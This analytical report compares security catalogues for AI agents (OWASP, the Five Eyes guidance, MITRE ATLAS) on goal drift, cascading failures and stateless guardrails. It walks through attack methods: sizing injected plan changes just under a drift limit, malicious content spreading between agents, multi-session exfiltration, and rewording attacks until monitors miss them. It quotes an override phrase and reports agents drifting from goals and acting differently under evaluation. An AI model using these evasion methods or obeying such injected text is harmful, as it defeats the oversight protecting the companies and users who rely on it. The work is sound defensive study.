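Gradual changes are harder to stop with a rule about single actions. For example, a purchasing agent might divide a monthly budget among approved suppliers. An attacker controls one of them, supplier X, and sends a newsletter that the agent reads before making each monthly plan. Every issue gives the agent a plausible reason to buy a little more from X.

Let P₀ be the plan the company approved and Pₜ the plan after *t* changes. The distance *d* between two plans is the share of the budget that would have to move between suppliers to turn one plan into the other. The company's software accepts a new plan if it is close enough to the previous one:

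d(Pₜ, Pₜ₋₁) ≤ 0.10.

Each newsletter moves 0.03 of the budget to supplier X, so every change passes. All the changes go in the same direction, so after ten of them

d(P₁₀, P₀) = 10 × 0.03 = 0.30.

Nearly a third of the budget has moved, and the software has raised no alarm. An attacker who knew the limit could move 0.10 of the budget at each step and redirect up to all of it in ten steps. Comparing each plan with the approved one, under the same limit, would have raised an alarm.

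| Change | Distance from previous plan | Verdict | Distance from approved plan | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | Pass | 0.03 | Pass |
| 2 | 0.03 | Pass | 0.06 | Pass |
| 3 | 0.03 | Pass | 0.09 | Pass |
| 4 | 0.03 | Pass | 0.12 | Flag |
| 10, if nobody acts on the flag | 0.03 | Pass | 0.30 | Flag |

The check that fails here uses history, since it has to store last month's plan. If the approved plan never changes, it is one of the fixed rules, and the check that works can be stateless. That check needs a protected record of the latest authorised version only if the company revises the plan. Whether a control catches drift therefore depends on which earlier state it stores, because an attacker has already altered the most recent one.

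Comparison with the approved plan also has a drawback. If supplier X really does become cheaper, the agent will soon reach the limit for a good reason, and someone will have to approve a new plan. That approval can allow the drift to resume. A manager who sees only the latest change of 0.03 may well approve it every month, and if each approved plan becomes the new reference, the company is again comparing each plan with the one before. The manager needs to see the total change since the last full review.

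Budget shares are also easier to compare than most goals, because they are numbers and most goals are sentences. Software can score how similar two sentences are in meaning, but it would probably give "pay suppliers after approval" and "pay suppliers before approval" a high score. A second model could detect the difference, though its results would vary more than those of a numerical comparison.

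### Measurements of goal drift

Neither OWASP's taxonomy nor the Five Eyes guidance covers how often agents drift or how far. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measures drift in agents trading stocks in a simulation. The researchers gave each agent an explicit goal in its system prompt, then exposed it to competing objectives through the environment and tracked how far its conduct departed from the goal as the run went on.

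Every model tested drifted to some degree. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. A token is a word or part of a word, so that is about the length of a novel. As the context grew longer, models became more likely to continue patterns in the text, and this tendency was associated with drift. An agent may therefore repeat what it has been doing even when its instructions call for something else.

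*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading simulation with newer models and found them largely robust to drift, even under adversarial pressure. But when the newer models continued from the recorded history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued the drift. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 resisted it consistently.

The second result matters more for the catalogues because it places much of the problem in stored state. A company that upgrades its model but keeps the old conversation may also keep the old drift, and an agent that takes over a half-finished task may inherit drift from the previous agent. Neither case requires an attacker. Starting the new model with a fresh context and the original goal would be a state-limiting control, but it would discard any useful work in the history.

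The two studies are weaker evidence about gradual plan injection because the pressures in a trading simulation differ from an attacker's carefully sized steps, and neither study tested the catalogues' controls. Menon and colleagues also found preliminary signs of the same effect in a hospital triage setting.

### What each control can catch

OWASP's Playbook 1 covers T6, T7 and T8 (untraceable actions) with eleven recommendations. By a rough count, four of them need a record of earlier events: counting an agent's requests to change its goals, looking for anomalies in its decisions, analysing how often people override it, and flagging refusals that later turn into approvals. None of the four requires comparing the current goal with the original. The closest recommendation, "goal consistency validation", could mean that comparison, but OWASP doesn't say what the goal must be consistent with.

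The ratings below are judgements based on how the controls work. They cover recommendations from the Top 10, the Five Eyes guidance and the playbook.

| Control | Goal replaced at once | Goal moved by small steps | No attacker | Needs a stored reference goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separating instructions from data | Good | Fair | None | No |
| Filtering inputs | Fair | Poor if it reads one message at a time | None | No |
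| Human approval | Good for actions that trigger it | Poor if the person sees only the latest step | Good for actions that trigger it | No, but the reviewer needs one to notice drift |
| Review by a second model | Good | Depends on whether it sees the original goal | Fair | Yes, for drift |
| Goal-consistency validation | Good | Good if it uses the original goal | Poor if the goal stays the same | Yes |
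| Counting requests to change the goal | Poor | Poor | None | No |

Playbook 1 does not recommend separating instructions from data, even though doing so addresses the cause that OWASP itself gives for T6. The Top 10 is better on this point because it advises treating all natural-language input as untrusted before it can influence the agent's goals. Velida quotes this advice and shows one way to follow it, with an agent he built to answer questions about his fitness data. The agent's tools accept only dates and numbers in a fixed format, which leaves little room for an instruction, and they return structured data without free text.

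Few business agents can avoid free text completely, since reading emails is often their job. For these agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a clear instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and both outrank text from tools. That should help against an email containing "ignore all previous instructions", but it is less certain to prevent drift. Menon and colleagues found that a model's ability to follow such a hierarchy poorly predicted whether it would keep to its goal.

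Unlike most of the other controls, a human reviewer can stop an action whether or not an attacker is behind it. The Five Eyes agencies sensibly insist that designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. An agent that had lost track of its goal might also misjudge which actions were risky. In the purchasing example, though, every order is routine and goes to an approved supplier, so no rule about high-impact actions would send it to a person.

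Whether a second model helps depends on the information it receives. Under T6, OWASP recommends that another model check the agent and flag significant deviations from its goal, so the checking model needs some record of that goal. The Five Eyes agencies recommend a second agent that checks new tasks against policy before execution. This agent would approve all ten plans in the purchasing example if the company's policy allows purchases from supplier X. If it read the same long history, it could also inherit the first agent's problem, much as the newer models did in the trading simulation.

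Counting requests to change the goal is the weakest control on the list. OWASP expects repeated attempts to indicate manipulation, and the count might catch an attacker who tries many versions of an injection, but a successful direct injection may need only one attempt. In gradual plan injection, the attacker adds sub-goals and may never ask to change the main goal, so the count could stay at zero, as it would have for the gym assistant.

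The Five Eyes agencies recommend adversarial tests for specification gaming before deployment, but warn that agents may behave differently when an evaluation appears to be under way. They also advise operators to check whether an agent's observed behaviour matches its stated intentions. This could expose some deception, but it would not have caught an assistant that openly planned to free up a place by removing someone from a list.

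### Who keeps the original goal, and who may change it?

Goal-consistency validation and the stronger form of second-model review both need a trustworthy copy of the goal. The catalogues only partly address where to keep that copy.

The Five Eyes agencies describe the comparison most clearly. They tell operators to monitor for goal drift "by comparing active objectives against approved baseline specifications before execution". They also ask for cryptographic integrity checks on task definitions and constraints, which would reveal an edit to the stored goal. But they don't say where to keep the baseline, who approves it or how to replace it. They advise operators to deny agents write access to logs, but don't say the same about the baseline.

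Where the reference goal is stored matters because an attacker may be able to change it together with the agent's current goal. MITRE's *Modify AI Agent Configuration* covers changes to an agent's system prompt and changes that switch off security settings such as human approval. If the reference goal is in the same configuration, one edit can alter both goals and remove the rule requiring a person to approve the change, so comparing the goals would show no difference.

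ASI01 gives the most guidance on authorising changes to an agent's goals. Velida quotes OWASP as saying there that developers should lock system prompts and that goal changes must go through configuration management and human approval. Velida keeps his agent's prompt in a Microsoft cloud configuration service, where only administrators can edit it and an audit log records each edit. The agent loads the prompt once at start-up, and no user message or tool result can alter it after that. For an agent with one fixed purpose, this setup answers both questions fairly well.

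It doesn't cover the goal a user sets for a particular task. A user may ask a travel-booking agent for a flight to Rome and then decide on Milan. The agent should accept that change without an administrator's approval, but it should not make the same change because of an instruction in an email. The system therefore has to identify the source of the request, which again requires provenance. Even provenance can mislead, since users often paste in text that someone else wrote.

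For task goals, OWASP suggests in ASI01 that developers consider an "intent capsule", a signed envelope that binds the declared goal, its constraints and its context to each cycle of the agent's work. If the goal changes partway through, it no longer matches the envelope. OWASP calls this an emerging pattern and, in the passage Velida quotes, doesn't specify who should hold the signing key. Like memory snapshots, the key has to stay out of the agent's reach. Velida has not built an intent capsule. His agent can only read data, so he considers the risk from a changed goal small.

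OWASP's taxonomy also has a rule for authorising changes, which requires "dual-agent verification" before an agent can modify its own operational goals. The rule is in Playbook 5, on human oversight, but is missing from Playbook 1, on goal manipulation. As with the validation of memories, OWASP doesn't say whether the second agent should have separate information.

LatticeFlow's framework divides ASI01 into four controls and attaches tests for agents built on Anthropic's managed platform, but it lists no test for the fourth control, monitoring for goal drift. One of the ASI01 tests checks whether system prompts define the agent's goals and permitted actions. Another checks whether the developer has defined approval steps for high-risk actions. A related test under ASI09, the entry on human trust, checks whether the platform can detect plans that diverge from an approved workflow. A developer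 could pass every ASI01 test that concerns stored goals without showing that anyone would notice a goal that changed by 0.03 at a time.

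## How do the catalogues treat cascading failures?

A cascading failure needs at least two components, because one component's mistake has to become another's input, whereas a false memory or a shifted goal can do all its damage inside one agent. The first mistake may be small, and every agent after it may work as designed.

### How a fault spreads and comes back

*Cascading failures in agentic AI*, a guide by the security vendor Adversa AI, gives an invented example with two agents. A pricing agent raises prices when stock is low. An inventory agent treats high prices as a sign that demand has dropped, so it orders less. Neither agent has information about the other. The pricing agent misreads the stock as 1,000 units instead of 1,100 and raises the price from $100 to $103. In response, the inventory agent orders 5 per cent less. Stock then actually falls, so the pricing agent raises the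 price again, to $108.

In Adversa AI's account, the price reaches $298 after ten cycles and orders fall by 76 per cent. Ten rises of 3 per cent would only bring the price to $134, so the agents would have to react more strongly each time to produce those figures. The mechanism is still plausible. After a few cycles the shortage is real, so the pricing agent's latest reading would match the warehouse, and the mistake would be visible only in the first reading.

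False statements can similarly return to the agent that made them. Suppose a research agent writes in a shared file that a supplier is insolvent, and a reporting agent repeats this in a weekly summary. When the research agent later reads the summary, it looks like a second source for the claim. Only a record of each statement's source would show that both have the same origin.

Correcting the original error may not stop the cascade. *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, Henderson and Nagpal's early draft of OWASP's Top 10 entry on the subject, points out that agents may already have saved plans or goals based on the bad data. It adds that agents can connect to new tools and to each other while running, so a fault may spread through a connection that nobody designed.

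### Four threats in the older list

OWASP's taxonomy mentions cascading failures several times but has no threat of that name. It covers them under four threats, whose controls are in three playbooks.

In T5, Cascading Hallucination Attacks, a single agent can reinforce its own error by recalling it from memory or relying on it when critiquing its own work. Several agents can also reinforce an error through their messages. In one scenario, false exchange rates lead agents to negotiate currency deals at unrealistic prices. All four T5 scenarios involve an attacker, although OWASP's introductory example, the misread financial transaction, does not.

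T12, Agent Communication Poisoning, covers attacks on the messages between agents. An attacker may plant false data, forge messages that claim a consensus, or provoke disagreements until the agents can no longer solve problems together.

T13, Rogue Agents, includes the "infectious backdoor", in which one compromised agent in a financial system puts malicious logic into its reasoning. Other agents read its output and pass the logic on until transaction approval is compromised throughout the system. This scenario differs from T12 mainly in where the content starts, and an agent that receives the content may not be able to tell the two apart.

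In T4, Resource Overload, work spreads when agents trigger their own tasks and start further processes, which can make demand for computing power grow exponentially. OWASP calls one of the scenarios "Memory Cascade Failure", but "memory" here means the computer's working memory rather than what an agent remembers.

| What spreads | OWASP taxonomy | Controls | Top 10 for agents | Five Eyes guidance |
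|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false statement that agents repeat and store | T5 | Playbook 2 | ASI08 | Structure, under orchestration |
| False data that an attacker puts in messages | T12 | Playbook 6 | ASI07 for the message, ASI08 for the spread | Structure, under communication and rogue agents |
| Malicious instructions from a compromised agent | T13 | Playbook 6 | ASI10 for the agent, ASI08 for the spread | Structure, under rogue agents |
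| Excessive work | T4 | Playbook 3 | ASI08, if it spreads | Structure, under orchestration |
| An honest error | T5 is the closest, though OWASP defines it as an attack | Playbook 2 | ASI08 | Structure, under orchestration |

### Does ASI08 name a cause or a consequence?

ASI08, Cascading Failures, is named for a consequence. Adversa AI quotes OWASP as saying that the entry concerns "the propagation and amplification of faults rather than their origin". Adversa AI attributes the sentence to the older taxonomy, but it more likely comes from the Top 10, because the ASI codes belong to that list.

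Snyk's training lesson *Cascading Failures* gives a rule for avoiding double counting. A problem limited to one compromised agent or input belongs under another entry, such as memory poisoning or supply chain compromise. ASI08 covers how the defect then spreads across agents, sessions or domains. If an attacker plants a false refund policy in one agent's memory, the case is ASI06. If four other agents adopt the policy, the case is both ASI06, for the poisoned memory, and ASI08, for the spread.

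Henderson and Nagpal's draft has no such rule. They list corrupted memory, poisoned messages and supply chain contamination as common examples of cascading failure, though each has its own entry in the Top 10. A company that followed the draft could have filed almost any serious incident involving several agents under ASI08.

The rule still leaves the boundary vague. Snyk says a cascade causes "measurable fan-out" but gives no number, so two analysts could disagree about a case in which only one other agent repeated the error. Measuring the spread also requires logs. A company with poor records might identify the first defect but never find out how far it spread, and so record too few cascades. This may be why OWASP, according to Adversa AI, maps ASI08 to T8 (untraceable actions) as well as T5. The mapping oddly omits T12, even though one of T12's scenarios has "Cascade Poisoning" in its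 title.

An entry for a consequence, such as a cascading failure, is useful because some controls work whatever the cause. For example, separating two groups of agents limits the damage from both hallucinations and attacks. ATLAS has a gap in its coverage of cascades. Henderson and Nagpal link their draft to four ATLAS techniques: direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection, denial of service, and exfiltration. These describe how a cascade might begin or what harm it might do, but not how it spreads.

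### Structural risks in the Five Eyes guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate structural risks with a scenario in which planning, retrieval and execution agents hand tasks to one another with little validation. A small flaw in the coordinating software makes the agents replan repeatedly and pass on ambiguous subtasks, until the extra messages and tool calls strain the system. Some components then partially fail, and agents fill the gaps with hallucinated outputs that other agents accept as true. In this degraded state, one agent picks a malicious or misconfigured tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system and compromises another agent.

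In OWASP's terms, the scenario involves T4, T5, T17 and either T12 or T13. It begins with an ordinary software flaw. The overload causes the false statements, a connection that a team could easily miss if it assigned these threats to different people. The agencies' account has the opposite drawback, since it has no separate entry for each stage.

To find such connections, the agencies also recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It searches for unsafe interactions between parts of a system, including between parts that each work correctly. It suits the pricing example, where testing either agent alone would reveal nothing wrong. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, likewise says that combining safe agents doesn't guarantee a safe multi-agent system. Its report lists cascading reliability failures,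 in which agents pass on and reinforce one another's erratic mistakes, among six main ways such systems fail.

### When does a fault grow?

A simple model from the study of epidemics shows why the number of connections matters. Suppose *k* other agents read each faulty output, and each of them adopts the fault with probability *p* and produces one faulty output of its own. On average, each faulty output then leads to *kp* new ones, and the expected number at step *n* is

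Fₙ = (kp)ⁿ.

The fault tends to grow if *kp* is above 1 and dies out if *kp* is below 1. With *p* = 0.3, the threshold lies between three and four readers.

| Step | Expected faulty outputs, *k* = 3 (*kp* = 0.9) | Expected faulty outputs, *k* = 4 (*kp* = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 38.3 |

A fault that dies out can still do damage. With *k* = 3, the expected total over all steps is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 faulty outputs, including the original.

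Chance also matters. With *k* = 4, the probability *q* that a single fault eventually dies out is the smallest solution of

q = (0.7 + 0.3q)⁴,

which is about 0.6. So most single faults disappear even in a system where faults tend to grow. Both the Five Eyes agencies and Henderson and Nagpal recommend chaos testing, in which engineers cause failures on purpose to see how a system copes. A team that injected one fault and watched it vanish would have learned little. Even five separate trials would all end harmlessly about 8 per cent of the time.

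Under this model, even a mediocre check can be worth having. With *k* = 4, a check only has to stop just over a sixth of faulty outputs to bring *kp* below 1. This assumes that the check misses faults at random. If a plausible falsehood gets past the check every time, its *p* stays at 0.3 and it keeps spreading.

Real systems differ from the model. They have a finite number of agents, so a fault spreads more slowly once most of them have it. Connections are uneven, and an error by a coordinating agent that all the others read will spread much faster than an error by an agent with few connections. Agents also don't decide independently, since one that has read the same claim from three others may be more likely to accept it. A faulty memory can produce bad outputs for weeks, whereas each agent in the model can produce only one bad output. The model also treats all faults as equally harmful.

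### Experiments on spread

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to a million agents built on LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads both images and text. In each round the agents chatted in random pairs, with one asking a question and the other answering. The researchers placed a specially crafted image in one agent's memory. When that agent asked a question, it retrieved the image and sent it with the question, and its partner stored it. The image eventually reached almost all the agents and caused them to behave harmfully, without further action by the researchers.

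The researchers described the spread with an equation that includes two things missing from the simpler model, a finite population and recovery. Let *c* be the share of infected agents, β the chance that an infected agent passes the image on when it asks a question, and γ the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. Then

dc/dt = (β/2)·c(1 − c) − γc.

The factor of one half is there because only half the agents ask questions in any round. The infection dies out if β ≤ 2γ, so a defence can work by removing stored infections quickly as well as by blocking new ones. The setting was artificial, though, since few companies let agents chat with random partners.

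The way agents are connected has also affected the outcome in more realistic systems. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang et al., 2025) introduced mistakes into the responses of agents in six systems and measured performance on four kinds of task. Performance fell by 5.5 per cent where one agent supervised others that worked together, and by 10.5 and 23.7 per cent in the other two arrangements, a chain and a group of equals. Letting agents challenge one another's outputs and adding an inspector to review and correct messages recovered up to 96.4 per cent of the errors. The result supports checking messages as they pass between agents, but the injected errors were mistakes in tasks such as writing code, where a reviewer can often see what is wrong.

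In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) planted hostile content where one agent would read it. The content could redirect the system so that another agent ran the attacker's code. With GPT-4o, attacks through web pages succeeded in 58 to 90 per cent of trials, depending on the software that coordinated the agents. Some attacks worked even when the individual agents resisted prompt injection and refused harmful actions, so testing each agent separately would have given false reassurance.

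*Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a newer test method called MAS-FIRE, which injects fifteen types of fault by changing prompts, rewriting responses or rerouting messages. Eight types arise within one agent, such as memory loss and hallucination, and seven arise between agents, such as blind trust, message storms and broadcast amplification.

Meiklejohn reports a result that complicates the advice to limit connections. Shared message pools, which let agents read a common record of messages, gave a 25 per cent advantage against memory faults, presumably because an agent that has lost information can find it again in the pool. But a pool also increases *k*, the number of agents that read each faulty output in the spread model, so it may help false information spread.

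None of these experiments tested a catalogue's controls together. GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 are also old models, and newer ones may adopt fewer false or malicious outputs.

### What each control does to the spread

OWASP's Playbook 6 covers T12, T13 and T14 with twenty recommendations. By a rough count, nine need a record of earlier events. Six are in the detective step, but two, trust scores and quotas, are in the proactive step. Playbook 4 has no such recommendations in its proactive step, so OWASP makes somewhat more use of history to prevent harm in Playbook 6.

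| Control | Kind | Effect on the spread | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output validation | Usually a stateless check | Lowers *p* | Misses plausible errors |
| Message signing | Mostly a stateless check | Lowers *p* for forged messages | Genuine agents can sign false claims |
| Network segmentation | Closest to a state-limiting control | Lowers *k* | Blocks useful information too |
| Rate limits and quotas | Session or history check | Slow it down | A fault may need few messages |
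| Circuit breaker that counts failures | History check | Cuts a connection | Has to recognise a failure first |
| Trust scores | History check | Lower *p* for agents with a poor record | A reliable agent's first error passes |
| Consensus | Usually a stateless check on the current votes | Lowers *p* if the agents are independent | Shared errors |

Output validation can work well when the rule is fixed. In another of Adversa AI's examples, a user asks to transfer $100 and a planning agent passes the amount on as $1,000. A compliance agent approves the transfer because it checks the original amount against the $500 limit, and the last agent relies on that approval. Applying the limit to the amount being sent would have stopped the payment. If the planning agent had written $400, the transfer would have been within the limit, and only a session check comparing it with the user's original request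 would have caught the error.

The rule itself can also change during a cascade. In Henderson and Nagpal's trading scenario, a compromised agent reports false market sentiment, and a risk agent responds by raising the firm's trading limits. The later trades are within the new limits, so compliance monitoring finds no violation. The original limits would have stayed in place if raising them had required a person.

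A valid signature shows who signed a message, but not whether its content is true. The pricing agent could sign its report of 1,000 units, and every recipient could verify the signature, even if the warehouse held 1,100. Signing would stop an attacker who forges messages (T12), but not an infectious backdoor, because the compromised agent signs its messages with its own key and so do the agents that repeat them.

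Segmentation limits how far a fault can spread even if nobody recognises it. If engineers divide twelve agents into three unconnected groups of four, a fault in one group can reach at most four agents. Most companies will need some links between groups, and each link has to carry useful information without carrying faults. OWASP advises limiting communication according to agents' roles, which reduces *k* without cutting groups off. The security vendor Aikido reports that the Top 10 introduces a principle of "least agency", under which an agent gets only the autonomy its task requires. This would limit the harm each faulty agent can do, even if the number of faulty agents stayed the same.

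Rate limits mainly delay cascading failures. If agents may send ten messages an hour and the rest wait in a queue, the fault still reaches every reader eventually and *kp* doesn't change. The delay may give a person time to step in, which matters because Adversa AI warns that some cascades finish within seconds. Rate limits work better against overload, where the number of messages is itself the problem.

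The term "circuit breaker" refers to two different controls. In conventional software, a circuit breaker counts failed calls to a service, stops further calls after too many failures, and later allows a test call through. It therefore depends on history, but it usually counts only failures that software reports, such as timeouts, so it would miss a well-formed false statement. Henderson and Nagpal use the term for validation checkpoints at each handoff between agents, which could be stateless. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08* recommends circuit breakers between the agent that plans and the agent that executes. Buyers should ask whether a product's circuit breaker keeps any count of past events.

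Trust scores use more history, but past reliability may be a poor guide in a cascade. An agent that has been right for a year still has a high score when it first reads poisoned data, so other agents are especially likely to believe it. And if agents lose points for disagreeing with their peers, the one agent that rejects a spreading falsehood will lose trust.

### When agents agree because they share an error

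OWASP and the Five Eyes agencies both recommend that several agents agree before high-risk actions. Suppose five agents vote, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong together is

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.009,

or about 0.9 per cent. If instead all five rely on one source that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and repeat whatever it says, the majority is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The vote adds nothing, but a reviewer who sees five approvals may feel much more confident than one who sees a single approval.

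Separate agents don't make independent errors if they run on the same model. Even different models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard's data, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Errors were more alike when models shared a developer or an architecture, and the larger, more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

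The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise operators to confirm critical facts against multiple sources and to use redundant agents that check each other's outputs. The first recommendation is stronger because it asks for separate evidence. The agencies don't say that the redundant agents should use different models or data, and OWASP's recommendations on consensus have the same gap. In the pricing example, five copies of the pricing agent would all agree to raise the price if they read the same wrong stock figure. A person counting the boxes could have caught the error.

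### Removing a fault after it has spread

OWASP's Playbook 6 tells operators to isolate a rogue agent together with its memory and communication history. That could stop new faulty outputs from that agent, but other agents may already have stored earlier ones. Operators then have to know which agents read those outputs and what they did with them. Playbook 2 recommends tracking the lineage of knowledge, but Playbook 6 doesn't tell teams to use that record to find the other affected agents.

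The Five Eyes agencies recommend rolling a system back to known-good behaviour, which is difficult when the agents are connected. If operators restore only the first agent, another agent that still holds the false statement can send it back. Restoring all the agents together prevents this but can't reverse their earlier actions outside the system. In Adversa AI's example, operators could reset both agents, but the warehouse would still be short of stock, and the pricing agent would be right to raise the price again.

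## What do checks that judge one request at a time miss?

Suppose a company's agent emails the monthly accounts to the auditor, and last week the agent changed the auditor's address in the contacts database. A clerk may have asked for the change because the auditor moved to another firm, or an invoice may have contained a hidden instruction to make it. Today's request to send the accounts to the auditor is the same in either case.

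A stateless check must return the same verdict in both cases, so if it blocks the attack, it also blocks the honest request.

### Two histories, one verdict

Suppose an attack and a legitimate task end in the same request. A check that sees only that request gives the same result for both, because the earlier steps can't affect it. Applying the check to every earlier step doesn't help if each of those steps also occurs in normal work. For example, updating an address is routine, so a check that flags every update will mostly flag legitimate ones.

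Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, prove a more general version. Suppose that everything a monitor receives over a whole run has the same probability distribution under an attack as under some matching honest work. Then

Pr(alarm | attack) = Pr(alarm | honest work).

To catch 95 per cent of such attacks, the monitor would also have to flag 95 per cent of the matching honest runs. A more capable model would do no better, because it still wouldn't receive the information that distinguishes the two cases.

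This condition is hard to meet. Wu and colleagues point out that even a monitor that forgets everything between tasks may not meet it, because the agent may recall all the pieces of an attack at the last step, where the monitor can read them together. Keeping a log is also not enough by itself, because the log would have to record that the new address came from the invoice.

A guardrail that keeps no record of earlier requests also lets an attacker try again without past failures counting against them. If it stops 95 per cent of attempts and its failures are independent, the chance that at least one of fourteen attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 per cent. But the failures may not be independent. In one of the researchers' own tests, attacks succeeded in 2.9 per cent of five-round runs against a guardrail that reset after each task. The rate rose to 6.2 per cent with ten rounds but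 was no higher with twenty.

### What a fixed rule can still stop

A stateless check can still stop some attacks with a long history. For example, the company could let the agent send accounts only to addresses that the finance director has approved. If the check receives the actual address, the two requests are no longer identical, and the check can block the attacker's address without knowing how it got into the database. The rule can't work if the check receives only the words "the auditor".

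*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a monitor of this kind can stop every harmful action and nothing else, provided that it observes every action, can stop any of them, and someone has listed the harmful ones in advance. Listing them is easy for actions like "delete the audit logs" but hard for actions like "tell a customer something about a colleague".

An agent can break a user's limit through a series of actions that are each permitted. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a calendar task in which each disclosure was permitted but the user had limited the total. Without a guard, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it did so in 20 of 60, which is no measurable improvement. With a guard that added up what the agent had already disclosed, it never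 exceeded the limit in 60 runs, and this guard raised no false alarms in 120 harmless runs. A second agent never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so the benefit of keeping a running total depends on the model.

### Where the harm builds up

An agent's context usually resets between sessions, so an attack spread over many sessions needs something else to carry it forward. Azarafrooz argues that files and tool results often do this, rather than the agent's memory. In one type of attack that works this way, one session lists files, another reads a configuration file, a third summarises the credentials in it, and a final session sends a "report" to an outside address.

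In a mosaic attack, someone asks hundreds of individually harmless questions in separate sessions and assembles the answers into a map of the company's staff or network. Wiping the agent's memory every night wouldn't hinder this, because the attacker keeps the answers, and a check that the stored state is intact would find nothing wrong. The company would need a record of what it had already disclosed and to whom, though an attacker could split the questions among several accounts.

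### How CSTM-Bench tests detectors

Azarafrooz built CSTM-Bench, released in April 2026, to measure how well detectors find such attacks. It has 26 attack scenarios, each in a different category. Some escalate gradually, some combine fragments that look unrelated, and some pass sensitive material through a harmless-looking intermediate such as a summary. Each scenario contains about four attack fragments on average, mixed with ordinary work. A short policy for the agent's role defines what counts as a violation. For example, a customer-support agent may discuss orders but not share credentials.

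The benchmark also has 28 harmless scenarios. Half contain only ordinary work, and the other half resemble attacks but stay within the policy. An example of the second kind is a long run of approvals that ends with a request for one more.

All three detectors use the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differ mainly in what they read:

- The per-session judge reads the user's messages from one session at a time and keeps nothing. Sessions in the benchmark contain about one message each, so this is close to a stateless check.
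- The full-log correlator reads every message from every session in order, in a single call. The longest log filled about 15 per cent of the model's context window, so the detector never had to drop anything.
- The coreset reader gives the model only messages that depart from what is normal for the agent's role, up to a maximum of 50. An automatic filter selects them by comparing each message with examples that comply with the policy.

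The benchmark has two versions. The first uses the scenarios as generated. For the second, a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, reworded the sessions that the per-session judge had flagged, with up to six attempts at each. It had to keep concrete details such as file paths and web addresses, and it succeeded with 90 of 113 sessions.

### What the three detectors caught

| Detector | Attacks caught, original wording | Attacks caught, reworded | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, attack-like work |
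|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-session judge | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full-log correlator | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Coreset reader | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The detector without memory caught every attack in the original version, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's opening claim that such attacks get past guardrails because no single message carries the payload. It missed 12 of the 26 attack scenarios only after an adversary that could query it repeatedly reworded them. (The paper also says that the rewording fully cleared 14 scenarios, but only 12 fits the detector's score.) The detector also raised false alarms in 12 of the 28 harmless scenarios.

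The full-log correlator, which reads the whole history, caught five of the 12 reworded attacks that the judge missed, but it missed six that the judge caught. This was apparently because one suspicious session looked minor among dozens presented as authorised work. One of these six attacks plants something in the agent's memory. Five attacks got past all three detectors, including one that passes a request through a sub-agent and one in which several agents collude.

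The benchmark's headline score combines detection with running costs:

score = 0.7 × F₁ + 0.3 × S.

F₁ is the harmonic mean of the share of attacks caught and one minus the false-alarm rate, so it is high only when both are. S measures how much of the coreset reader's selection stays in the same order from one scan to the next, which matters because a model can reuse its earlier computation on unchanged text. The full-log correlator makes no such selection, so it gets an S of 1 by default, while the coreset reader has a measured S of 0.44. The full-log correlator therefore gets the higher score on both versions, although its F₁ is lower (0.81 against 0.93 on the original wording). Azarafrooz says F₁ is the fair comparison.

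The measure of early detection also falls short of its purpose, which is to show whether a detector raised the alarm before the final harmful step. The full-log correlator runs once, after the last message has arrived, and when it recognises an attack, the scoring marks every fragment as detected. The results therefore show whether a detector can recognise an attack in a finished log, which is easier than stopping one.

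The coreset reader's improvement must have come from the filter that drops ordinary messages or from the different prompt that this detector received. Azarafrooz attributes it to a small, bounded memory, but the attack scenarios contain only 22 to 40 messages each, so a store with room for 50 would never have filled up. Because the scenarios are so short, the benchmark also provides little evidence about attacks that run over hundreds of sessions, though some of its category descriptions allow for them.

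Azarafrooz also acknowledges that the data are synthetic, one person at one company designed everything, all the detectors use one model family, and nobody tuned the prompts. The samples are small, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap, running from about 54 to 86 per cent for the coreset reader's 19 out of 26 and from about 32 to 68 per cent for the full-log correlator's 13.

### The case for a stateless guardrail

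*SingGuard-NSFA*, from Ant Group, is deliberately stateless. It is meant to inspect requests before the agent does anything, because agents act quickly and some actions are irreversible. Companies also run agents on very different infrastructure, and a guardrail that reads a single piece of text works on almost any of it, while one that has to follow sessions is harder to install and scale.

Because of this choice, the guardrail's taxonomy includes a risk only if a single request or response could reveal it. Its seven broad domains are divided into 28 risks and 185 variants, according to whether they threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability. Five domains concern requests, such as prompt injection and tool abuse, and two concern the agent's responses. The taxonomy counts OWASP's memory poisoning as covered, but this can only mean a message that is recognisable by itself as an attempt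 to plant something. It would not cover the travel agent that is repeatedly given a false price.

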